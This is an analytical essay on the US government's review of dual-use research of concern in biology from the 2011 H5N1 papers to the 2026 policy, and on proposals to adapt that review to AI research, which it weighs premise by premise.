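# Is the life-sciences system for reviewing dual-use research a sound model for AI research?

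## How the United States reviewed dual-use research in biology

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads can help health officials prepare for an epidemic, but it can also help someone start one. Between 2012 and 2026, the United States government required special review of a small part of the biology research it funded, which it called dual use research of concern (DURC). Reviewers asked whether anyone could turn a project's results into a serious and widespread threat and, if so, what the researchers should do about it. Some scholars now propose the same kind of review for artificial intelligence research.

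### Two papers on bird flu

In the autumn of 2011, two leading journals were considering papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted his group's to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected people and hardly ever passed between them, but it had killed 59% of those known to have caught it. Both groups reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Until then, scientists had not known whether the virus could spread this way among mammals. The finding was a useful warning, but the papers also described how to produce the altered viruses.

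The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, what the journals should do. The board made a unanimous, non-binding recommendation to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members called this unprecedented in the life sciences in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this type. The World Health Organization then held a meeting in Geneva. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), a briefing for NIH's advisers, reports that the participants preferred publishing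 the full papers later to publishing redacted versions immediately.

On March 29 and 30 the board met again, read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The 12 members in the majority thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, so Fouchier's paper would not enable misuse in the near term. They also expected the findings to help officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's viruses looked as pathogenic as the parent strain, that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and that the benefits for surveillance would be slow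 to arrive.

The review started when few good choices remained, whoever was right about the virus. The viruses already existed, and editors and peer reviewers had read the methods. Results also get out through seminars, posters and conference abstracts, all of which appear in Patterson's chart of the research process. If the journals had cut the details, the government had no working channel for passing them to the health officials who needed them. In March the board was still asking for one and warning that it raised hard legal questions. NSABB concluded that institutions and funders should find dual-use problems early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready.

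The episode is strong evidence that review at publication comes too late, but weaker evidence that early review would have gone well. Eighteen specialists split two to one even with the finished data, and a reviewer reading a grant proposal has much less information.

### The three-step filter

In response, the government published the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* on March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review. The policy required federal agencies to screen the unclassified life-sciences research they conducted or funded, including new proposals and progress reports, in three steps.

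The first step was to check whether a project involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins. The list included the Ebola and Marburg viruses, the smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and two viruses that threaten livestock. A project that involved none of the 15 needed no further review under this process.

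Step two was a list of seven effects. Five of them concern what an altered agent can do:

- cause more harm
- defeat immunity or a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification
- resist drugs and other countermeasures, or escape detection
- survive, spread or disperse more easily
- infect different hosts or tissues

The sixth effect is to make a host population more susceptible to the agent, and the seventh is to bring back a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated. A project met this step if it produced one of the seven effects, aimed to produce one, or could reasonably be expected to. A project was therefore still in scope if the researcher did not intend to make a virus more transmissible but could see that it might happen.

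The third step was to judge whether the work met the definition of DURC. Research is DURC if scientists can reasonably anticipate, based on current understanding, that it will produce knowledge, products or techniques that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The threat may be to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, national security, or materiel (food, water, equipment and supplies).

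A few adjectives and adverbs set most of that definition's limits. Patterson noted that most life-sciences research is conceivably dual-use, so a definition without limits would cover nearly all of biology. The board's earlier definition referred only to "a threat"; the government narrowed it by adding "significant" and "broad". "Directly" excludes findings that a wrongdoer would have to develop much further before they became dangerous. None of these words has a set threshold, and the 2012 policy did not define "reasonably anticipated" either. Patterson told NIH's advisers that deciding whether research was DURC was more of a judgment call than the reviews scientists already knew, such as those for animal experiments or research on human subjects. Scientists' usual training did not cover how to think about misuse.

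Suppose a university team has a federal grant to study highly pathogenic bird flu and wants to know what would allow the virus to infect a mammal that it does not infect now. The virus is on the list, and the team can expect to alter its host range, which is one of the seven effects. At step three, the reviewers consider how the results could be misused and decide that they would directly help someone trying to cause an outbreak, so the project is DURC. If the team had only compared how well existing vaccines work against existing strains, the review would most likely have ended at step two.

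Suppose a second team asks the same question about an animal coronavirus that is not among the 15. The team expects the same effect, and the danger to the public might be just as great. The project is excluded at step one, so the policy does not require anyone to consider the other two steps. The university may choose to review the work anyway, but the federal rules would not govern that review.

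The government knew the list was narrow. When it asked for public comment on the companion policy for institutions in 2013, one respondent suggested dropping the list and reviewing any project with one of the seven effects. *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), explains that officials kept the 15 agents because this kind of review would be new to many institutions, and that they would consider a wider scope once they had some experience. Few projects made it through all three steps.

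### Who did what

The 2012 policy gave duties to funding agencies. The 2014 policy, which took effect on September 24, 2015, also gave them to universities and other research institutions, on the reasoning that an institution knows best what happens in its own laboratories. It applied to any institution that received federal money for life-sciences research and worked with a listed agent, and it covered all of that institution's work with listed agents, whoever paid for it.

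The process began with the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. In the bird flu example, the investigator had to recognise that the virus was on the list, judge whether any of the seven effects applied, and refer the project to the institutional review entity. Officials originally planned for investigators only to identify the listed agent. Nine of the fourteen comments on this point favoured having them assess the effects too, while four objected that the assessment was subjective and that investigators lacked the expertise for it. OSTP decided that investigators should assess the effects.

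The institutional review entity was a committee of at least five people, some of whom had to understand biosafety and biosecurity. A university could set up a new committee or give the job to its existing biosafety committee. The committee checked the investigator's assessment, decided whether the project was DURC, and weighed risks against benefits with the investigator's help. The institution then had 30 days to tell the funding agency the outcome. It had to report every project that reached step three, even those found not to be DURC, so the agency could see how committees were applying the definition.

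If the committee decided that a project was dual-use research of concern (DURC), the institution had 90 days from that decision to send the agency a draft risk mitigation plan. The agency then had 60 days from receipt to finalise and approve it. The DURC work was not to go ahead without an approved plan, so it could wait about five months if the institution and the agency both used all their time. Once the plan was approved, the committee reviewed it at least once a year. The institution, not the committee, was responsible for compliance and could lose federal funding if it broke the rules.

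The U.S. Government listed measures of varying severity for a risk mitigation plan. The milder ones included changing the design of an experiment, adding safety or security precautions, checking whether existing medicines worked against the altered agent, and watching for further worrying results. A plan could also settle how, when and how widely the researchers would communicate their findings. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research or withhold funding. The DURC label did not by itself stop research. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of official answers to common questions, told researchers that DURC was often vitally important and that they could still conduct and publish it.

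OSTP asked whether institutions should review proposals before submitting them. In eight of thirteen comments, respondents pointed out that agencies fund fewer proposals than they receive, so much of this reviewing would be wasted. As a compromise, the final policy only required institutions to finish their review before the research began. This was still much earlier than the review in the H5N1 case, and under the 2012 policy the funding agency was meant to screen the proposal as well.

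### Three neighbouring sets of rules

DURC review is easy to confuse with other controls that applied to the same laboratories, sometimes to the same experiment.

| Rules | Main worry | What brings a project in | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DURC review | Misuse of the results, including information | A listed agent, one of seven effects, and the DURC definition | The institution's review entity and the funding agency |
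| P3CO review | A new or enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | The expected properties of the pathogen | A federal department, before its agency funds the work |
| Biosafety rules | Accidental infection or release | Under the NIH guidelines, work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | The institution's biosafety committee |
| Select agent regulations | Theft, loss and accidents | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent | Two federal regulators, under binding law |

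The select agent regulations are the rules closest to DURC review, because all 15 agents on the DURC list were also select agents. People who work with these agents must pass a security risk assessment by the FBI, and their institutions must secure the laboratory. But as NIH explained, the regulations do not apply to research information, and DURC review was meant to fill that gap. The bird flu papers came from two groups that had worked under the select agent rules, with periodic inspections, and NSABB found their safety conditions appropriate. The rules still allowed both groups to send journals the details that worried the board.

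Biosafety rules deal with accidents, and they are much older. NIH issued its guidelines on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, and compliance is a condition of its grants. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards.

P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, dates from 2017. It covered only research that could create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, so it left out most of the concerns behind the DURC policies, such as threats to crops. But it was not limited to the 15 agents. The invented coronavirus project, excluded at the first step of DURC review, could have gone to P3CO review if experts expected it to yield a virus able to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. P3CO review also happened at a different stage and a higher level, with a department reviewing the project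 before its agency decided whether to fund it.

### From 2012 to 2026

In May 2024 the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* merged the three policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 into one. It put DURC in Category 1, where it kept the three steps but greatly lengthened the list of agents and raised the number of effects from seven to nine. Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential went into Category 2, where a department-level review replaced P3CO. The new policy loosened the definition of DURC a little by dropping the word "broad" and replacing "directly" with wording that covered misuse with no modification or only a minor one. It also defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that experts see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, which is more than a bare technical possibility but less than confidence that it will happen. The institution's committee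 now had to finish its work before the agency decided on funding.

Institutions had a year, until May 6, 2025, to prepare for the 2024 policy, which drew on years of experience. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which condemned the existing oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research" as insufficient. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin in ways that increase, for example, its ability to cause disease or to spread. The order paused federal funding for the dangerous kind and called for a replacement policy within 120 days, according to NIH's *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security* (2025). On May 7 NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research in the world, rescinded its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, which had been in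 effect there for one day.

The replacement took 441 days. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026. It replaced the 2024 policy and the older oversight that policy had absorbed, but the select agent regulations stayed in force. Much of the new policy resembles the old system. The seven outcomes that define dangerous gain-of-function research are close to the seven effects of 2012, although they now apply to any biological agent, not just those on a list. Institutions still need a review entity of at least five members. Investigators have to assess their projects even earlier, and attest to the result in writing before they apply for funding.

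Under the DURC policies, a flagged project usually went ahead with a plan to manage its risks. The 2026 policy instead denies federal money to research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of one, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a new independent review body. The policy still uses the term "risk mitigation plan", but now for a plan to make sure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

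The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to publish their guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to have their committees ready. Until NIH had its own requirements in place, its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept on hold the projects that the agency had flagged under the 2025 order.

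## The proposal to apply the same review to AI research

The fullest proposal to review AI research in this way came from Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), two researchers at CEA-Saclay, a French research centre. Their article, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, published in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2024, proposed extending the DURC framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. It focused mainly on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They did not propose a ban, and they pointed out that risky virus research had continued despite the DURC label.

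"Dual use" has two meanings. In export control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. In research ethics, the term covers work with large benefits and large risks, whoever might misuse it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis began with the second meaning and suggested narrowing it to work with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. They argued that the mere possibility of misuse is too weak a test, since people commit crimes with kitchen knives but it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible.

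In their view, language models have more of that potential than other software. A single model can produce output for almost any purpose and convincingly impersonate people, and organisations increasingly rely on such models for decisions in fields like health care and finance. They also argued that the definition of DURC does not limit it to biology.

### Why biology and not nuclear physics

Grinbaum and Adomaitis thought nuclear energy, another common comparison for AI, was a worse one than biology. Uranium and plutonium are rare and international bodies monitor them, so doing harm with nuclear science takes a large, determined effort by a government. Language models are much easier to get. Some are free to download, and a group at Stanford had published a capable model, Alpaca, that others could reproduce cheaply. Biology had a similar change when a public registry of standard biological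 parts gave amateurs easy access to the tools of synthetic biology. In both biology and AI, responsibility falls on many individuals, laboratories and companies, whereas nuclear research depends on the political will of states.

Biology is a good comparison for people who adapt and share existing models, but less so for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable ones. Alpaca was cheap because its makers adapted a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce enough for governments to restrict, much as they restrict uranium. For frontier developers, the nuclear comparison is therefore stronger than Grinbaum and Adomaitis allowed.

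They also considered the objection that AI differs from biology because dangerous microbes usually exist in nature, while people make AI systems. They replied that the altered H5N1 viruses had not existed in nature either. That seems right, and a reviewer has little reason to care where a danger came from. A more important difference is that a biologist starts with a known virus, so a reviewer can ask how the experiment will change it.

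### The seven effects, restated for language models

The centre of the proposal is a table that takes the seven effects from biology and gives each a counterpart for language models. In shortened form:

| Effect of an experiment in biology | Counterpart for language models |
| --- | --- |
| The agent causes more harm | People can use models for disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| It defeats immunity or a vaccine | Models have developed faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
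| It resists countermeasures or escapes detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| It survives, spreads or disperses more easily | Models can disguise malicious code or text, and they write faster than people can keep control of |
| It infects different hosts or tissues | Copying a model is cheap, so more people can misuse one |
| A host population becomes more susceptible | People depend more on AI-generated content and trust their sources less |
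| A new agent appears, or an extinct one returns | Models can develop abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

From this they concluded that research on language models and generative AI can count as DURC.

Each effect in the left column is a change that a project might produce. A reviewer compares the virus the team expects to have at the end with the one it had at the start, and if the virus will be no more dangerous, the project does not meet the criterion. The right column mostly describes what language models in general can already do, or what they are doing to society, so a paper about language models can meet these criteria even if the project changes none of this.

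Some of the counterparts are also loose. A virus with a wider host range has more kinds of victim, but the AI counterpart concerns how many people can afford to become attackers. That may well be the more important question for AI, but it has little to do with host range. In 2004, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, started with the harm instead. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) recounts that the committee identified seven activities that could lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. To do the same for AI, a committee would start with a specific harm, such as an attack on hospital computers, and work out which kinds of project make it easier.

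In biology, the seven effects were also used together with the list of agents and the definition of DURC. Grinbaum and Adomaitis have no counterpart to the list, and they quote a definition from the 2004 report that is looser than the government's. In their wording, research qualifies if its results could be "directly diverted and/or pose a threat". The "and/or" means that any threat is enough, and the wording lacks the government's qualifiers "significant" and "broad".

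### Three invented papers

Suppose a committee receives three papers. The first describes a more accurate way to translate hospital appointment letters. The second describes a technique that cuts the cost of adapting any freely available model to a new task by 90%. The third presents a system that finds unknown security flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them, and the researchers plan to publish all the code.

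Under the restated criteria, the committee would flag all three papers and still not know which one to worry about. The hacking system plainly meets the criterion on cyberattacks, and the cheap technique meets the one on cost. The translation method meets another because it will lead hospitals and patients to depend more on AI-generated text. A model that writes better letters to patients can also write better fraudulent ones.

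The criteria would sort projects better if they described a change, as the biological ones do. A reviewer could ask whether a project makes some serious harm noticeably easier to cause than it is with existing tools. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar point about AI models trained on biological data, saying it is important to consider how much a model adds to the risk from existing technology such as search engines. This test would flag the hacking paper but not the translation paper. Defenders may also need a system like the one in the hacking paper, but in biology that argument belonged to the weighing of risks and benefits, which came after a committee had flagged a project.

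The technique for adapting models is harder to classify. It makes every use of language models cheaper, including harmful ones, but someone would still have to build something harmful with it. The 2012 definition covered only results that someone could directly misapply, so a reviewer who followed it would not flag this paper. Yet the technique might help more criminals than the hacking system would.

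Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, offers terms for this difference. A first-order risk comes from direct misuse of a technology. A higher-order risk comes from further technologies that people can develop with its help, for example when someone uses a language model to build a more specialised AI system for a malicious purpose. Language models carry both risks, but Hähnel thinks people have little experience of higher-order risks from earlier technologies. These risks are also very hard to estimate, because nobody knows in detail what people will build.

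This makes "directly" an awkward word to copy into a definition for AI research. Keeping it would lead reviewers to miss much of what is distinctive about the risk from language models, but dropping it would bring nearly all general-purpose AI research back within the definition. In NSABB's *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), two working groups recommended removing "directly misapplied" from the life-sciences definition because the term could limit the identification of research that poses significant threats. Under their proposal, though, a project would still have needed to involve a pathogen, toxin or similar agent and one of the seven effects. Without equivalent limits in AI, reviewers would have to rely on the definition alone to decide which projects to review.

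### A label without force

Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted to label language models dual-use research of concern (DURC) for the label's "symbolic and political value", and they could answer that they were not trying to sort projects. They accepted that the framework would lack "teeth" in AI, partly because the main developers do not rely on government money. They also accepted that it deals badly with long-term effects, such as what happens to a language when millions of people write with the same few models. But they thought the label would reflect a broad political awareness of how much these systems affect society, and would set rules for thinking about those effects in advance.

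They give little evidence for this. By their own account, the NSABB's recommendations in biology had no lasting impact on science, partly because researchers could hardly apply the wording. Their article also opens with a US executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Politicians produced all three without the DURC label. The label might do more good among researchers, since someone who has to consider how others could misuse a project may notice a danger they would otherwise have missed. But if the label already covers the whole field, nobody has to consider how others could misuse a particular project.

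Their recommendations have surprisingly little to do with reviewing projects either. They want developers and regulators to:

- test models for deliberate abuse with standard benchmarks, and for unintended harm with independent human testers
- check the quality of training data and look for bias in it
- put watermarks in machine-written text, so that people can tell it from human writing
- avoid filtering output so heavily that the language becomes sterile
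- set out how developers, users and others share responsibility

These measures may be sensible, but none of them requires anyone to review a research proposal, convene a committee or approve a plan before the work begins. Testing comes closest to such a review, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis call evaluation a cornerstone of DURC. But a biology committee evaluated what it expected a project to produce, whereas these testers would evaluate a model that already exists.

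They also want developers to publish the test results alongside the model. This is an odd requirement to borrow from a system designed to control dangerous information, because a detailed account of what a model can do for attackers might itself help them. Pannu and colleagues report that some companies keep the content of their biosecurity tests private for that reason.

### Four things that AI policy could copy

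People who recommend "the DURC framework" for AI can mean different things by it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis use the name for the definition and the seven effects, but also for the P3CO rules of 2017, which were a separate system. AI policy could copy the definition, the filter, the review bodies or the legal mechanism, and each would need its own justification.

The definition is the easiest part to copy. It would give AI researchers a term for work that could do serious harm, and perhaps a duty to think about it, but no procedure. Most of what Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose is at this level, and so is most of what Hähnel proposes. Hähnel would classify dual-use risks by whether they are first-order or higher-order, who would misuse the technology, and who would suffer, and hopes that this could help researchers recognise DURC in their own work. The two questions about people are a real addition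 because they distinguish cases that a list of effects would describe in the same words. For example, the system in the hacking paper would be much less dangerous if its developers gave it to twenty security firms they had vetted than if they posted it online.

Copying the filter requires criteria that some projects will not meet. Pannu and her colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, have gone furthest in writing them. They took the categories of dual-use research from US policy and matched each with examples of abilities that a biological AI model might have. At the time of writing, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the examples. They want governments and developers to turn the list into standard tests, beginning with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and to decide in advance which results would call for which safeguards.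 They say it would be extremely informative to learn that the vast majority of models cannot meaningfully do any of these things. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's restated criteria could not produce that result.

An advantage of the Johns Hopkins approach is that its models deal with biology, so the biological effects still apply. Most AI research would need counterparts for effects such as host range. The approach also moves review to a later stage, testing a finished model before its release rather than assessing a plan as a DURC committee did.

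Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, takes the opposite view on timing, arguing that safeguards have to start early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. The measures include early risk assessments, checklists, and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before a study. Research ethics committees would also examine how others might misuse the work. Brenneis mainly proposes copying the review bodies, but draws the parallel with medical ethics committees, which are older and more familiar than DURC review bodies.

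Others who know the record of life-sciences review would rather wait for evidence of danger before imposing restrictions. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about a National Academies report on AI in the life sciences, describes a recommendation against blanket restrictions based on hypothetical future risks. Under the if-then approach, restrictions would depend on specified conditions.

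Both sides can cite the bird flu papers, because review came too late, but the experts disagreed even when they had the finished data. For AI, the right time for review may depend on who does the work. A company can keep a trained model on its own servers while it runs tests, so it loses little by waiting. University norms and incentives favour the open release of code and models, as Pannu and her colleagues observe. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

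Journals could also conduct the review. At a 2025 workshop on sharing computational biology, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan described a committee that the American Society for Microbiology set up after the H5N1 controversy. It gives papers that involve DURC an extra review by a diverse group of experts. According to the National Academies, the society had asked some authors for changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds.

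Few people propose copying the legal lever, the threat of losing federal funding, for AI. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024), a literature review of 204 sources, comes closest. One of its hypotheses is that most, if not all, AI development needs to come under the DURC regime immediately. Taken literally, this would mean copying all four things at once. Undheim cites the preprint by Grinbaum and Adomaitis for the idea of broadening the regime, and adds several papers that warn about AI's dual uses. Those warnings are a reason to want some kind of control, but they do not show that DURC review would provide it.

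### How the biology policies treated computational research

The people who ran the biology review system had to decide whether to extend it to research done entirely on computers, which biologists call "in silico". This includes modelling how a virus spreads, comparing genes and, increasingly, using AI to design proteins.

In January 2023 the NSABB's working groups proposed expanding the review of laboratory research from 15 agents to any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent that researchers could reasonably expect to show one of the seven effects. Their draft recommended against reviewing bioinformatics, modelling and other in silico approaches "at this time", though it asked researchers to be aware of the risks and the government to keep assessing them. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), the experts approved the draft recommendations unanimously. The board that advised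 on the framework thus declined to extend it even to computational biology in the same year that Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed extending it to language models in general.

In its 2024 policy, the U.S. Government went a little further. It mentioned AI by name and recognised that computational work could contribute to dual-use knowledge. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever funded it, if the work could lead to models that directly enable someone to design a novel agent or toxin or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share results and data responsibly. This process is close to DURC review, but it was voluntary guidance, set out in a part of the policy on research outside its scope.

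The 2026 policy does not repeat that advice. It states that purely computational research "is not prohibited", even if researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents. The one exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", which means certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals. That exception depends on who takes part in the research, not on how dangerous the design is. If a team then proposes to create or modify the agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply. The U.S. Government also told OSTP to convene an interagency group on developments where biology and AI meet. Under the policy, the group only monitors these developments and has no power over individual projects, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls it an oversight body that will review the technology.

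The administration did see risks in computational work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. But the administration also wanted more AI in science, and biotechnology was a priority of its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI.

Biology policy can also exempt computational work because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the organism, and the 2026 policy applies when a funded team plans to do so. But the policy does not cover a malicious reader who works from a published design without federal funding. DURC review was supposed to deal with this kind of misuse by outsiders. Other checks can cover part of the gap. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening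 of online orders for synthetic DNA. Such a rule would apply to customers whether or not they had federal funding.

Much AI research has no such later stage. If the code from the invented hacking paper is posted online, anyone can download it and use it the same day, without a laboratory or materials that a supplier could refuse to sell. So the biology policies are a poor precedent for either side of the debate about AI. Copying their treatment of computational work would exempt almost all AI research, but that treatment made sense mainly because a physical step came afterwards.

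### The argument in six premises

The case for using DURC review as a model for AI research can be put as an argument with six premises:

1. The criteria can be restated for AI, so that a reviewer can apply them to an AI project.
2. Review finds the dangerous work.
3. Its scope can be drawn well: rules can take in most of the dangerous projects without taking in large numbers of harmless ones.
4. Its cost, in money, delay and research that people give up, is tolerable.
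5. Its institutions and legitimacy carry over, so that committees for AI could have the expertise they need and the trust of researchers and the public.
6. It can reach those who do the research, including companies that take no government grants.

Copying only the definition requires little more than the first premise. Copying the filter also requires the next three, because a filter isn't worth having if it misses the dangerous work, flags everything, or does more harm than good. The fifth premise matters if committees have to make the decisions, and the sixth matters if those decisions are meant to be binding.

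Only the first premise is mainly a question of wording, and attempts to settle it have had mixed results so far. Grinbaum and Adomaitis show that each effect can have a counterpart in AI, but their counterparts fit every project. Pannu and her colleagues have a promising list for biological models, though someone still has to turn it into tests. For general-purpose AI, one can write a criterion that covers the hacking system but not the translation method. Nobody in this literature has a good criterion for the cheap adaptation technique, and a lot of AI research resembles that technique more than it resembles the other two examples.

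## What the small number of flagged projects shows

Reviewers flagged very few biology projects as dual-use research of concern (DURC). Critics take this to mean that the system was too weak to matter. Defenders reply that very little research is dangerous, and that review did some good even when it flagged nothing. The two sides disagree about whether review finds the dangerous work, which can't be judged from the number of flagged projects unless one also knows how many projects were dangerous.

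### The counts

In April 2012, a month after the first DURC policy came out, senators asked officials how much of this research the government was funding. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), includes figures from Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. NIAID had just reviewed its projects to comply with the policy. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security described his department's review. Later figures come from *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report covers the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH.

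| What officials counted | Number examined | Number flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIAID's outside grants and contracts, 2012 | 381 | 10 as DURC |
| NIAID's in-house projects, 2012 | 404 | 0 |
| NIAID's in-house manuscripts, 2012 | 147 | 0 |
| Homeland Security projects, per year, as of 2012 | about 225 | 5 to 10 in the highest of three tiers |
| NIH proposals and projects on the 15 listed agents, per year, December 2017 to June 2024 | about 200 to 300 | not published |
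| Proposals sent to P3CO review, up to July 2025 | not published | 4 |

NIAID flagged 2.6% of its outside grants and contracts and none of its own work. Seven of the ten flagged projects concerned influenza, and the others concerned anthrax, plague and botulism. Most of the risky experiments may have involved influenza. But the inventory also took place during a public row over bird flu, when worrying influenza projects were easy to recognize.

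The Homeland Security figures are not quite comparable because the department sorted projects partly by the seven effects and partly by whether they might look like a breach of arms control agreements. A project in its top tier was therefore not necessarily DURC. Fauci was sure that the Department of Defense also had some DURC, though probably very little, but he gave no number.

NIH's later figure of 200 to 300 projects covers only the first step of the filter, the check for a listed agent. It also counts a multi-year project once each year, so adding the yearly figures would count some projects more than once. If NIH had flagged these projects at the rate NIAID did in 2012, it would have had five to eight flagged projects at any one time. That is a rough guess, since the two inventories may not have counted the same things.

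HHS has better numbers than these but does not publish them. Under the 2012 policy, agencies had to report to the White House twice a year on how many projects used a listed agent, how many of those they expected to produce one of the seven effects, and how many met the definition of DURC. The reports would show how many projects dropped out at each step. GAO examined the December 2024 report but did not publish its totals. Without those totals, the public cannot calculate a figure for the whole government.

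Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not publish such information because no rule required it. Security does not seem to prevent publication, since the federal programme that regulates select agents publishes an annual count of the restricted experiments it has reviewed, approved and denied. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist who testified alongside Fauci in 2012, had already asked for an anonymised account of NIAID's ten cases so that other scientists could learn what had caused concern and how it was handled. In January 2026 GAO was still recommending that HHS share the outcomes of its risk reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

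More is public about P3CO review. It had received three proposals by January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and four by July 2025, all from NIH. Three became acceptable for funding after changes, and the fourth was not funded. None was approved unchanged, which suggests that NIH referred only the clearest cases. If it had also sent doubtful ones, reviewers would probably have approved some unchanged. Four cases are too few to be confident of this, and HHS does not publish how many proposals its agencies screened before NIH chose these.

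There is less evidence on manuscripts. NIAID found no dual-use research of concern in 147 papers by its own scientists. The American Society for Microbiology's extra reviews led to changes but no rejections on safety or security grounds, so counting only rejections would miss the cases where review led to changes.

### Four explanations

Dangerous work may be rare. Fauci told the senators that almost any work with a microbe is dual-use but very little of it is DURC, and his inventory fits that view. Kari Debbink of Johns Hopkins University said at a January 2023 meeting that researchers in the field understand the risks of their work and take them seriously (NSABB, 2023). One weakness of the inventory is that NIAID was judging research it had chosen to fund. Paul Keim, then acting chair of the NSABB, told the same Senate hearing that funding agencies and investigators have inherent conflicts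 of interest, and that the new policy needed outsiders to look at how it was working.

The scope of the DURC policies may have been too narrow. The main official evidence is the NSABB's 2023 evaluation. Finding 8 of the draft report, NSABB (2023), was that the policies appeared to have achieved their original intent, which was to establish a shared system of federal and local review to identify DURC and reduce its risks. But the board added that the policies' scope "limits its success to a small fraction of the life sciences research enterprise".

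Neither half of that finding shows whether the rules catch the dangerous projects. A government can set up a shared system of review, as intended, and still miss most of them. Covering a small fraction of research is not in itself a bad result, because most biology is harmless. Rules that covered 1% of projects would be excellent if that 1% included all the dangerous ones. The board evidently doubted that the rules covered them all, since it also recommended extending review to every pathogen. But it based its findings on meetings, listening sessions, public comments and consultations with officials, researchers and security experts, none of which could measure how many dangerous projects the rules had left out.

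Carrie Wolinetz, who had run science policy at NIH and later worked on it at the White House, gave senators a similar assessment in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024). She thought the policy's short list of agents encouraged "checkbox compliance", because anyone who did not work with those 15 agents could ignore the policy and its purpose. But she also thought the policy had done more than decades of debate to make scientists and institutions alert to the misuse of information. She said it made people pause and think about the risks, though it was never designed to stop experiments. If she is right, a count of flagged projects leaves out much of the benefit. Her evidence for the change in attitudes is her own experience, and she had helped to run the system.

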